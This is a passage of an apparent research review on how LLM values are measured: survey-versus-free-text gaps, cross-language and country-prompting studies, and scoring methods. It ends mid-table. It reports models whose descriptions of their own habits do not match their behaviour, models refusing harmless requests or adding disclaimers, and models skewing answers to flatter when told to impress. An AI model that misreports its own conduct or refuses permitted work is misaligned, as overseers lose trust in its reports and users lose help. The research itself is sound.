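Further evidence comes from four base models and the chat models made from them. With the original PVQ items, the value being measured accounted for 61 percent of the variation in the chat models' answers, compared with 42 percent for the base models. With the rewritten items, it accounted for about 45 percent for both. Chat training seems to strengthen the expected answer mainly where the model can recognize the question.

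A different repair leaves the statements obvious but removes the reward for choosing the nicer one. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models the roles of 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the distortion is

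d = (average shift between the two instructions) / (standard deviation of the shifts)

with the sign set so that a positive number means a more flattering answer. The distortion was large when models rated 60 statements one at a time. It shrank substantially when the same statements came in 30 pairs and the model had to say which described the person better. The two statements in a pair were almost equally flattering, at most 0.18 points apart on a nine-point scale, so neither choice improved the impression much. The answers still reflected the assigned personalities fairly well.

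The method measures how much an instruction changes the answers, so it would find no distortion in a model that gave the most flattering answer under both instructions. The study covered personality traits rather than values, so nobody has yet shown that matched pairs bring a model's answers to a value survey closer to its free text.

Recognizable items may also make role-playing look better than it is. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as, for example, an older person or someone on the political right, then compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.60 for the PVQ-40 and −0.03 for reply probabilities. The second average combines large values of opposite sign, such as −0.59 for men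 and 0.62 for women. This pattern would appear if naming any group moved the probabilities in much the same direction. Country prompting could have the same weakness, although this experiment didn't test it.

### Are reply probabilities behavior?

GPT-4o wrote the replies in Value Portrait, and the models that Song and colleagues tested might never write anything like them. A model could give one prewritten reply a higher probability than another because the first is shorter or closer to the model's own style, and then recommend something else when a user asks.

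Song and colleagues answer that scoring values in free text is error-prone, whereas human data supports the link between the prewritten replies and values. They also checked whether these replies were plausible for each model. For every question, they had the model write ten replies and ranked these with the five prewritten ones by probability. The highest-ranked prewritten reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15, which they take as evidence that the prewritten replies are within the range of what the models write.

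The models differed widely around the median. For four models the best prewritten reply usually ranked first, but for the other four its median rank was between 9 and 11. For both Gemma models it was 11, so on at least half of the questions all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any prewritten one. Top ranks are hard to interpret because the ranking used summed log-probabilities, which favor short texts, and GPT-4o's instructions limited its replies to 25 to 50 words.

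The paper's title is therefore less accurate than its description of the score as something between a questionnaire and free writing. The result shows that questionnaire answers don't carry over to another measure of the same values. It adds to the evidence from studies of actual free text, such as *STONIC*, but can't replace it.

### Free text lets a model stay neutral

Many survey formats require a model to pick a side, while in a chat it can reply that it depends. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters by adding neutral options to two kinds of question.

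To measure stated preferences, researchers asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favored some values over others, and ranked the values by how often they won, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. These rankings measured what economists call revealed preferences, meaning preferences inferred from choices. In some versions the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

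When neither task allowed neutral answers, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. Allowing neutral answers only in the stated task raised the correlation for many models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing them in the dilemmas too brought the correlation close to or below zero for many models.

The improvement makes sense if some forced answers are nearly random and add noise to the ranking. A neutral option removes those comparisons and leaves the ones where the model has a firmer preference.

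The collapse occurred because some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices to rank 16 values. Neutral answers also made up between 48 and 100 percent of answers in the stated task. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90 percent of them, only 12 pairs determine its whole ranking. A correlation near zero may therefore mean that there is hardly any ranking to compare, not that the model chooses against its stated values.

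Both tasks were multiple choice, so the study offers only indirect evidence about free text. But free text resembles the version with neutral options throughout, because the model can avoid taking a side. Bravansky and colleagues found that GPT-4o did so in about a third of its free replies. If a survey forces a choice and the model hedges with users, its survey answers and free replies will differ even if all of them are accurate.

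Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. The results were inconsistent and often worse, with a lower correlation for the Claude models. They note that an earlier study had improved alignment by about 23 percent with three values and about 4 percent with six. This kind of prompt may not be enough to make a model follow a list of 16 priorities.

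### Real situations set values against each other

A respondent can give every PVQ item a high rating, because agreeing that security matters doesn't require them to rate freedom lower. Someone giving advice often has to choose one value over another. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

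Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Zhang and colleagues took 12 opposing pairs and wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario for each. In a conflict between power and universalism, for example, a country plans a project that would give it control of a region but devastate nature downstream. GPT-4o turned each scenario into several detailed questions and scored from 1 to 6 how strongly each reply expressed a value.

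The researchers subtracted each model's average score, so the results show which values gained or lost importance relative to the others. The table compares the conflicts with the same models' answers to the 40-item PVQ.

| Value | Average change from PVQ to conflicts | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
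| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities. That description fits universalism and benevolence, because concern for all of humanity gives way to concern for people one is close to. It fits tradition and conformity less well. The two values are adjacent on Schwartz's circle but moved in opposite directions, and respecting custom is no more practical than following rules.

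The comparison also changes two things at once, because the scenarios add both a difficult trade-off and the concrete details of a story. The study has no concrete scenarios without a conflict, so it can't show how much of the shift comes from each.

Its other experiments show that the ranking changes easily. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for its side of a conflict, lower when the model took no role, and lowest when the model argued for the other side. Telling GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-Max to follow a single value put that value first every time, even power, which had ranked ninth and tenth in the two models. Models evidently follow one value far more easily than a list of 16.

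Pressure also changed how the models ranked values. When the prompt demanded an immediate choice and warned of systemic failure, security became more important in all ten models and tradition became less important in nine. In ordinary conflicts, tradition had been more important than on the questionnaire in all ten. A questionnaire adjusted to match a model's advice in ordinary conflicts would therefore still predict its advice in an emergency incorrectly.

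This flexibility had some limits. When prompts invited criticism of a value, all ten models criticized stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition, but none was critical of universalism or self-direction on average. Universalism had still dropped in priority in the conflicts between values, so a model can defend a value in principle and yet favor a competing one.

### Self-descriptions need not match behavior

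All these explanations assume that a good enough question would get a model to describe its behavior accurately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested that assumption with questions written about things chatbots do. Such questions should work better than human questionnaires if the human ones fail because they ask about human traits.

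Contreras wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The 100 best items formed five groups, and the results were highly consistent. When he split the data in half, the same groups appeared in both halves.

He then had the 25 models answer 20 ordinary user requests five times each, which gave 2,500 samples. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the samples on the same five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

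| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI raters largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves had almost no relation to the human ratings. In the most telling case, guardedness, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was −0.14, although the human ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of almost 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

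Verbosity came closest to matching, but its confidence interval also includes zero, and models that described themselves as wordy wrote hardly more words than the others (r = 0.12). With only 25 models, the result for any single trait is uncertain. The average across traits is more precise, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. These traits are habits of style and caution, not values like security or tradition, and each had only four requests designed to bring it out.

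A model's description of its own habits also depends on how the researcher asks for it. Contreras measured the same habits with direct statements and with short scenarios in which the model chose one of four reactions. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (r = −0.07).

Contreras suggests that later training teaches models to describe themselves as good assistants without making their behavior match. Song and colleagues' comparisons of paired base and chat models offer some support. Scores on benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose after training in 11 of 12 comparisons when measured by questionnaire, but in only 7 of 12 when measured by reply probabilities.

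The same data are also evidence against chat training as the main cause of the gap in values. The PVQ and reply probabilities agreed about as poorly before the training (0.32) as after it (0.34), so the training is unlikely to have created the gap. Agreement did fall for personality traits, from 0.53 to 0.28, and four pairs are too few to settle the matter.

### What better questions could fix

If transparent items cause the gap, researchers should be able to narrow it by rewriting them. Rewriting the PVQ closed about a quarter of the gap between 0.31 and 0.74, the level that two questionnaires reach with each other. A more thorough rewrite might do better, and pairing equally flattering statements could remove more of the bias towards approved answers. But the small improvement so far suggests that most of the gap has other causes.

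To account for neutrality, researchers can offer a neutral option and report how often the model chooses it. This would keep arbitrary choices from being counted as values. If the model has no preference, no rewording of the question will reveal one, and its forced-choice answers will keep differing from its free text as long as it hedges with users.

Because values can conflict, questionnaires that ask about one value at a time will probably continue to give different results from free text. Questions that require a choice between values could bring the results closer, but a model's ranking of values also changes with the role and the pressure in the prompt. A researcher would have to sample the situations in which people use the model and accept several rankings instead of one.

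Inaccurate self-description looks the hardest problem to fix with better questions, because Contreras had already replaced the human vocabulary and obtained consistent answers. Different training might make models describe themselves more accurately. Until someone shows that it does, researchers who want to know how cautious a model is should measure caution in its replies to users rather than ask the model.

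## Whether results hold in other languages and countries

Most of the studies so far questioned models in English. Whether their results hold for someone who writes in Arabic, or from Nigeria, depends on three things that researchers often treat as one. A model's default position may change with the language of the prompt. Country prompting may or may not bring the model's answers closer to those of people in the named country. And either effect may appear in survey answers but not in open-ended ones.

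When a model's answers change with the language of the question, they don't necessarily become more like the answers of people who speak that language. A model's answers could be less like Egyptians' answers in Arabic than in English, so studies need to measure the size of a change separately from its direction.

### The same survey in eight languages

When an answer changes with the language, the cause may be the translation rather than the model. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, reduced this problem by using questions that human translators had prepared for the 2017 European Values Study, a large international survey. They matched 142 questions across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and released the set as the Multilingual European Value Survey. They wanted to know whether a model expresses the same views in every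 language, like a polyglot, or answers like a different person in each.

They used 24 of the questions, each with five options including a neutral one. They asked each question in all eight languages and all 120 orders of the options, with letters or numbers as labels and three ways of ending the prompt, for a total of 5,760 versions per question. They took the label the model found most probable as its answer. Of more than thirty open-weight models, only seven were consistent enough in a trial on ten questions to be kept for the full test. Even the most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer to only 59 percent of the versions, or 77 percent after the options were merged into agree, neutral and disagree.

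To find out how much of this variation came from language, the researchers calculated how much uncertainty about the answer disappears for someone who knows the language of the question:

information = H(answer) − H(answer, given the language)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four. The entropy is 1 bit overall and 0 within each language, so language gives 1 bit of information about the answer. If the model instead agrees half the time in every language, the entropy is 1 bit both overall and within each language, so language gives no information about the answer.

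Across the seven models, language carried between 0.19 and 0.35 bits of information about the answer on average. For Llama 3.1 70B, it removed about 22 percent of the uncertainty. Labat and colleagues conclude that language was more informative than anything else they varied, including option order. But this ranking comes from a correction that favors features with few possible values, and the study used eight languages and 120 option orders. In the uncorrected figures, order was slightly more informative than language in four of the seven models. Some correction is justified, because dividing answers into 120 groups creates apparent information by chance, though only about 0.03 bits here. It is fairer to say that language matters about as much as option order, or somewhat more.

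The effect depends heavily on the question. In all eight languages, all seven models rejected discrimination against women in hiring. They also almost always agreed that same-sex couples make equally good parents. Their answers to questions about work and family varied. Asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three.

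Labat and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may have fixed the models' positions on discrimination in every language while leaving their positions on duties to parents or employers free to vary, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a model could appear to hold the same values across languages in a survey full of questions about gender equality, but different values in a survey about family duties.

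They also didn't compare the models with human respondents, as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) did in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They gave ten models 63 items from the World Values Survey (WVS) and Hofstede's questionnaire in 11 languages, using translations corrected by native speakers. Some prompts also asked for answers from a named culture's perspective. Both the language and the named culture changed the answers, but naming a culture brought them closer to the answers of that country's people than using its language did. Doing both brought them no closer than naming the culture in English.

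This is evidence against the idea that a model has a separate set of Egyptian values that it expresses when asked in Arabic. If it did, asking in Arabic should move its answers closer to Egyptians' answers even when it has already been told to answer as an Egyptian. The ten models also gave similar answers regardless of where their developers were based. Their answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on subjects such as social tolerance, and they stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Neutrality may partly explain this odd grouping, because neutral answers are close to those of any country whose averages are near the middle of the scale.

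### Political positions in English, Spanish and French

Language can also change which of two models looks more left-wing. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test four times in each of three languages. In the table, lower scores are further left on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social axis.

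| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Economic, French | Social, English | Social, Spanish | Social, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

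Mistral Large was the least left-wing of the five models in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order between English and another language, depending on the language and axis. Some of these swaps mean little, since the three OpenAI models scored within 0.07 of each other on the economic axis in English. The models were still broadly left-libertarian in every language, since all five stayed on the economic left and only GPT-3.5 in French fell outside the libertarian half.

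Using French shifted GPT-3.5 to the right by 4.8 units and GPT-5.2 to the left by 1.7, so researchers can't correct for the language by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked the translations by retranslating the English test with DeepL, which worded 55 of the 62 Spanish propositions differently from the official version. In the original results, 13 shifts between languages had held up when the researchers resampled the propositions. With the new translations, 12 of the 13 kept their direction and held up under resampling again, so a few bad translations are unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Individual figures were less reliable, and one of Qwen2.5's differences between Spanish and French changed sign.

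Other studies differ on how large language effects are. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Helwe and colleagues (2025) found that changing the prompt's language moved 15 models about two and a half times as far on the Political Compass as assigning them a nationality did. Weeber and colleagues (2026) found very few significant differences between five Western European languages, using 239 statements from voting advice tools. However, they kept only the six of fifteen models that passed a robustness check, which would remove many unstable answers. Helwe and colleagues measured how far a model moved, not whether it moved towards the views of the people concerned, so their result doesn't contradict Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's finding that specifying a nationality helps more than changing the language.

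### Country prompting in four recent models

The result depends on how the prompt brings in a country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, July 2026) compared four prompts on 101 World Values Survey questions, across 13 countries and seven languages. One prompt changed only the language, another added that the user was from a given country, a third told the model to answer as if it were from that country, and the fourth asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

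The researchers measured how much closer each prompt brought the model to people in the country:

gain = distance(English default, people) − distance(new answer, people)

For questions with ordered options, the distance is the Wasserstein distance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average distance between the default answers and the people's answers ranged from 0.31 to 0.37.

| Gain from | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
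|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User's country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answering as a person from there | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predicting a person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language moved three of the four models' answers slightly away from those of the people who speak it. Asking for predictions worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three country prompts worked about equally well. Even so, much of the change in the models' answers didn't bring them closer to people's answers. GPT-5.4's predictions were 0.261 from its default answers but only 0.073 closer to people's answers.

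The gains were largest for countries that differ sharply from English-speaking ones, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and on questions about religion. Predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States improved little, and Qwen's got worse. Trust in institutions was hard to predict throughout, and GPT-5.4 missed the high trust that Chinese respondents report. The models seem to predict broad contrasts between countries better than the details. Tao and colleagues' result for GPT-4o is consistent with this, since country prompting brought its answers much closer to Jordan's but further from Finland's.

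The distances can't fall to zero, however, because Wedgwood and colleagues collected only one answer per model, question, country and prompt. A single answer always differs from a divided population. In the earlier leisure example, even the closest answer was 0.170 away from Americans. Part of the remaining distance of about 0.3 is therefore unavoidable, and the models may be removing more of the avoidable distance than the table suggests.

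Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, avoided this problem by testing JEV, a model that writes no text and gives a probability for every option. They gave it Hofstede's 24 questions as 12 Saudi and 12 matching American characters, in English and Arabic. They then compared the difference between the two sets of answers, *d*, with the difference between the countries' published scores, *h*. Each difference is a list of six numbers, one per cultural dimension, and the share of the published difference that JEV reproduced is

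share = (d · h) / (h · h)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The share was 87 percent in English and 62 percent in Arabic. The difference came mainly from the language of the questions rather than the character descriptions. JEV's developer says the model is less accurate in languages other than English, so poorer comprehension could explain the drop.

The share counts only movement in the right direction, so even a share of 87 percent can leave large errors in other directions. When Asseri and Asseri counted errors in all directions, JEV's Saudi–American difference missed the published difference by about 60 percent of the published difference's size in both languages. For example, JEV's results showed Saudis as less oriented to the long term than Americans, while the published scores put Saudis slightly ahead. The published scores come from different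 samples and years, so they are only a rough guide to the correct answer.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Religion and gender roles are widely discussed, so models have had many chances to learn how countries differ on them. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested knowledge of more ordinary norms in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026). More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 15 behaviors, such as talking, kissing or reading a newspaper, for how appropriate they are in ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings, then compared the estimates with the actual averages.

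The researchers measured the size of the differences between societies separately from their pattern. If three societies have averages of −1, 0 and 1 and a model estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4, the estimates match the pattern perfectly (a correlation of 1), but their spread is only 40 percent of the real one. The four models' estimates had between 43 and 49 percent of the real spread, so all four made societies look much more alike than they are. The correlations were also weak, at 0.23 to 0.33.

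The weak correlations are a more serious problem than the understated differences. A forecaster who knows little should keep estimates close to the average, and squared errors are smallest when the spread of the estimates equals the correlation times the true spread. With correlations of about 0.3, the ideal spread would be about 30 percent of the true spread. The models' estimates understated the real differences but still varied more than the models' knowledge justified.

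Accuracy was much higher for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about what their society considers vulgar. About 70 percent of the human sample were students, so it was not representative. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about students, the correlation between its answers and the students' answers was only 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt.

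In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, asking in the local language raised correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. The clearest check used Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the US estimates were second closest. Americans' actual ratings, however, ranked only between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies. The models' default answers were closer to their estimates of Americans' ratings than to the actual ratings, which a comparison with survey data alone would not show.

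### Language effects in free text

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (November 2026) looked for language effects in about 74,000 passages written by 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten in response to neutral requests, such as one for a report about the topic.

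The "neutral point" is where the neutral passages fall between the two sides. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, x, that represents its meaning. A simple classifier then learns a set of weights, β, that separates the passages for and against, and scores each neutral passage:

score = 2 × σ(x · β) − 1

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A passage with a 70 percent probability of belonging to the "for" side scores 0.4, and one that is equally likely to belong to either side scores 0. The researchers repeated this with three conversion programs, standardized the results and averaged them.

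The researchers trained a separate classifier for every combination of model, language and topic, so the measurement uses no outside political scale. This also means that the neutral point doesn't represent a political position. If a model argues against immigration weakly in Thai and forcefully in English, the same neutral text can get different scores in the two languages. This could happen in practice, because in all 16 languages the models hedged their arguments against a position more than their arguments for it, by 0.18 to 0.71 points on a five-point scale.

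Amayuelas and colleagues report that language explains about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Language, including how its effect varies by topic, accounted for 7.4 percent of all variation, and everything related to the model accounted for 1.4 percent. But about 88 percent was between passages from the same model, language and topic, mostly because their prompts differed. No language leaned the same way on every topic.

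The models shared much of the pattern, since the average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. The languages themselves could explain this, but so could the prompts, because every model received the same translations by Claude Opus 4.7. Swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within one language moved the neutral point by 0.163, more than half the 0.284 shift from changing the language. One of the widest gaps, between Chinese and Portuguese, was on public transport, where the English prompts used the phrase "urban mobility". That gap seems at least as likely to come from a quirk of translation as from a difference in values.

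The researchers also tested whether neutral points followed national opinion by comparing them, on 11 topics, with the average WVS answers of each language's speakers. They found no detectable match on any topic. With only 16 languages, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before correcting for 11 tests, so the test could have missed a moderate link. The language of the prompt changes free text, but there is no sign so far that it brings the text closer to what speakers of that language think.

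### Claude's survey answers and its advice

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a constitution, a written statement of principles. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (March 2026), the independent researcher Parham Pourdavood tested whether the resulting models favor the values of particular countries. He selected 55 World Values Survey questions on which national averages differ widely, covering moral issues, gender, religion, tolerance, politics and the economy. He mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025.

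Claude answered each item five times as a survey question, and also answered a version rewritten as a request for advice. For example, the question of how justifiable homosexuality is became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out and whose family disagreed about how to react. Claude answered each request once with no country named and once for each of 12 countries, with the sentence "I'm writing to you from [country]" added, which produced 715 replies. The same Claude model then scored each reply on the original survey scale. A human scorer who checked 40 of them agreed closely with the model's scores.

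In the survey format, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (r = 0.861), the Netherlands (0.846) and New Zealand (0.844). The United States came 14th at 0.769, and Libya came last at 0.284. The 95 percent intervals for Germany (0.769 to 0.918) and the United States (0.627 to 0.861) overlap, so the order among Western countries is uncertain, but Libya is clearly lower.

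The correlations may also be inflated. The items' scales range from two to eleven points, and Pourdavood mentions standardizing the answers only for other analyses. If the correlations use the raw numbers, any two respondents will look somewhat alike, because everyone gives low numbers on two-point items and usually higher ones on ten-point items.

Naming the user's country made little difference to the advice. The average shift for a country ranged from −0.174 standard deviations for Bangladesh to 0.089 for France, with a mean absolute effect of 0.108. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. But these averages can hide real movement, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. Claude's survey answers were 10 for homosexuality and 1 for parents beating children, so moving towards any country's answers would lower the first number and raise the second.

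Pourdavood's count of which way answers moved avoids this problem. Of 545 combinations of item and country, 407 showed no change, 83 moved towards the country's average and 55 moved away. Claude therefore rarely adapted, though slightly more often than chance would suggest. Each request had only one reply, so some of the 138 changes may be ordinary variation between replies. The prompt was also weak, since someone writing from Egypt may not want typical Egyptian advice. Wedgwood and colleagues likewise found a gain of only 0.018 when they told the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the user was from. Telling a model to play a person from a country is a stronger instruction. In Bravansky and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's open-ended answers in that role matched the countries about as well as its multiple-choice answers did.

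The advice was rarely neutral. The scorer classified 61 percent of replies as balanced but leaning to one side, and 30 percent as openly directive. Only 5 percent gave both sides equal weight, and under 4 percent deferred to the user's culture or values. On gender and family, 80 percent of replies were directive, compared with 13 percent on moral issues such as abortion.

Pourdavood says that Claude expresses consistent values in its survey answers and its advice, but he doesn't compare the two numerically, even though both are on the same scales. Claude's survey answer on homosexuality was 10 on a ten-point scale, while the scorer never gave any of its advice more than 9, which suggests that the two differ. The highest national average on that item is 9.02, so Claude was above every country in its survey answer but not in its advice. Pourdavood acknowledges that the scorer may simply avoid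 the ends of the scale, but the survey result still can't be used as a measure of the values in Claude's advice.

The study also can't show that the constitution caused these values, because Pourdavood tested no model trained without one, and other developers' models lean towards Western countries too. Removing the survey instructions left Claude's answers almost unchanged where it still replied (r = 0.98), but this shows only that the instructions didn't create the values.

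### One respondent against 90 national averages

Pourdavood claims that on 31 of 47 items, Claude's average answer falls outside the range of national averages for the 90 surveyed countries and territories. He counted an item only if the whole 95 percent interval for Claude's average, calculated from its repeated answers, lay outside that range. On 40 of the 47 items, Claude gave the same answer every time, so the interval was a single point.

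The problem is that national averages vary less than individual answers. One item asks whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbors, and the only possible scores are 1 and 2. National averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so every individual answer falls outside their range. The study includes eight items about neighbors, and on any item like this, a consistent answer falls outside the range of national averages unless everyone in some country gives that same answer.

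Longer scales have the same problem. On the question about homosexuality, country averages run from 1.12 to 9.02, so an answer of 10 is above every country's average and an answer of 1 is below all of them. In the country with an average of 1.12, at least 88 percent of people must have answered 1, because the average would be higher if more than 12 percent had answered 2 or above.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for how common Claude's answers are among people. If a country's average is a distance *g* from the end of the scale, at least 1 − *g* of people chose that end. The table applies this to seven items on which Claude chose an end of the scale, using the country whose average is closest to Claude's answer on each item.

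| Item | Scale | Claude's answer | Range of national averages | Minimum share giving Claude's answer in the closest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents beating children | 1–10 | 1 | 1.23–6.01 | 77% |
| Women's equal rights | 1–11 | 11 | 6.08–10.74 | 74% |
| Men make better leaders | 1–4 | 4 | 1.73–3.69 | 69% |
| Drug addicts as neighbors | 1–2 | 2 | 1.01–1.64 | 64% |
| Death penalty | 1–10 | 1 | 1.67–7.18 | 33% |
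| Same-sex couples as parents | 1–5 | 1 | 1.75–4.63 | 25% |
| Homosexuality | 1–10 | 10 | 1.12–9.02 | 2% |

On the first four items, Claude gave the answer that most people in the closest country gave. These answers count as beyond all human populations only because a minority in that country answered differently. The true shares may be much higher than the minimums, especially in the last three rows.

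A defender of the claim could reply that the same model answers millions of people, so Claude's average matters in a way that one Dane's opinion does not. That is a fair reason to compare averages, but if everyone in a country switched to its most common answer, that country would also move beyond every other nation's average on many items. On this comparison, the finding would be mostly about Claude's lack of variation, which Santurkar and colleagues had already seen in text-davinci-003, and less about extreme values.

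A fairer test would be to count how many of each human respondent's answers to the 47 items fall outside the range of national averages, and see where Claude's 31 ranks among those counts. Wightman and colleagues showed with European data that researchers can compare models with individual people. Claude might still be unusual, since few people may take the most permissive or egalitarian position on so many subjects.

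## How values are read out of free text

A forced-choice answer needs little interpretation, because the model has already picked an option. When the model writes freely, a person, a trained classifier or another language model has to identify the values the text expresses. The scorer's mistakes become part of the result, as may have happened with Pourdavood's scores for Claude's advice.

Suppose a user asks whether she should take in her mother, who can no longer live alone, and a model replies:

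> Many families would expect you to move her in with you. But you don't have to give up your job to be a good daughter. Hire a carer for weekdays, spend Sundays with her, and ask her what she wants before you decide.

### Four ways to score the reply

The simplest method turns the reply into a survey answer. The scorer takes a survey statement, such as "adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents", and rates the reply's agreement with it from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Röttger, Kabir, Pourdavood and their colleagues used versions of this method. The scores can be compared directly with national surveys, but they leave out everything the survey question doesn't cover, such as the mother's right to decide for herself.

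A rubric instead measures how strongly a reply favors one named value. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, used this method on twelve models and more than 300,000 queries that each set two values against each other. They took the values from a list of 3,307 that Anthropic had compiled from Claude's conversations. According to a prompt printed in the full paper, a language model first writes out a range of ways to answer the query, starting from strong opposition to one value, while holding the other value constant. A judge, usually a Claude model, then scores each reply from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it).

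The standard deviation of the models' scores shows how much they disagree. If six models score 5 and six score 1, the standard deviation is 2. In more than 70,000 queries, some models favored a value that others opposed. But each query has its own range of answers, so a 4 on one query may not mean the same as a 4 on another.

A trained classifier scores many values at once. To build one for *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 model replies to questions meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 labelled each reply on 58 detailed value items, with −1 for opposition, 0 for no clear connection and +1 for support. It did this with five different prompts, and the team used the majority label. Where the five rounds disagreed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology chose the label. The team then converted the labels to the ten Schwartz values and trained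 classifiers to predict them.

The best classifier was right 83.2 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 63.0 percent for benevolence and over 93 percent for hedonism and stimulation. But the last two seldom came up, so a classifier that always answered 0 would probably do well on them too. The training material is very different from family advice. In one example, a reply listing the prices of hitmen gets +1 for achievement, apparently because it completes the task.

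The fourth method extracts value statements from the text before rating them. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, call it Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV). A language model breaks the text into short statements of what its author thinks. A second model, ValueLlama, then estimates whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it. If the statement is relevant and takes a side,

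score = P(support) − P(oppose)

Otherwise the statement doesn't count for that value. The final score is the average over the statements that do count.

From the reply about the mother, the first model might extract "a good daughter need not give up her job", "time with a parent matters" and "a parent should have a say in her own care". Suppose ValueLlama gives the first statement a 0.10 probability of supporting tradition and a 0.70 probability of opposing it, and classifies the other two as irrelevant to tradition. The score for tradition is then −0.60. The table uses invented scores to show how each method might score the reply, and another scorer could reasonably choose different ones.

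| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
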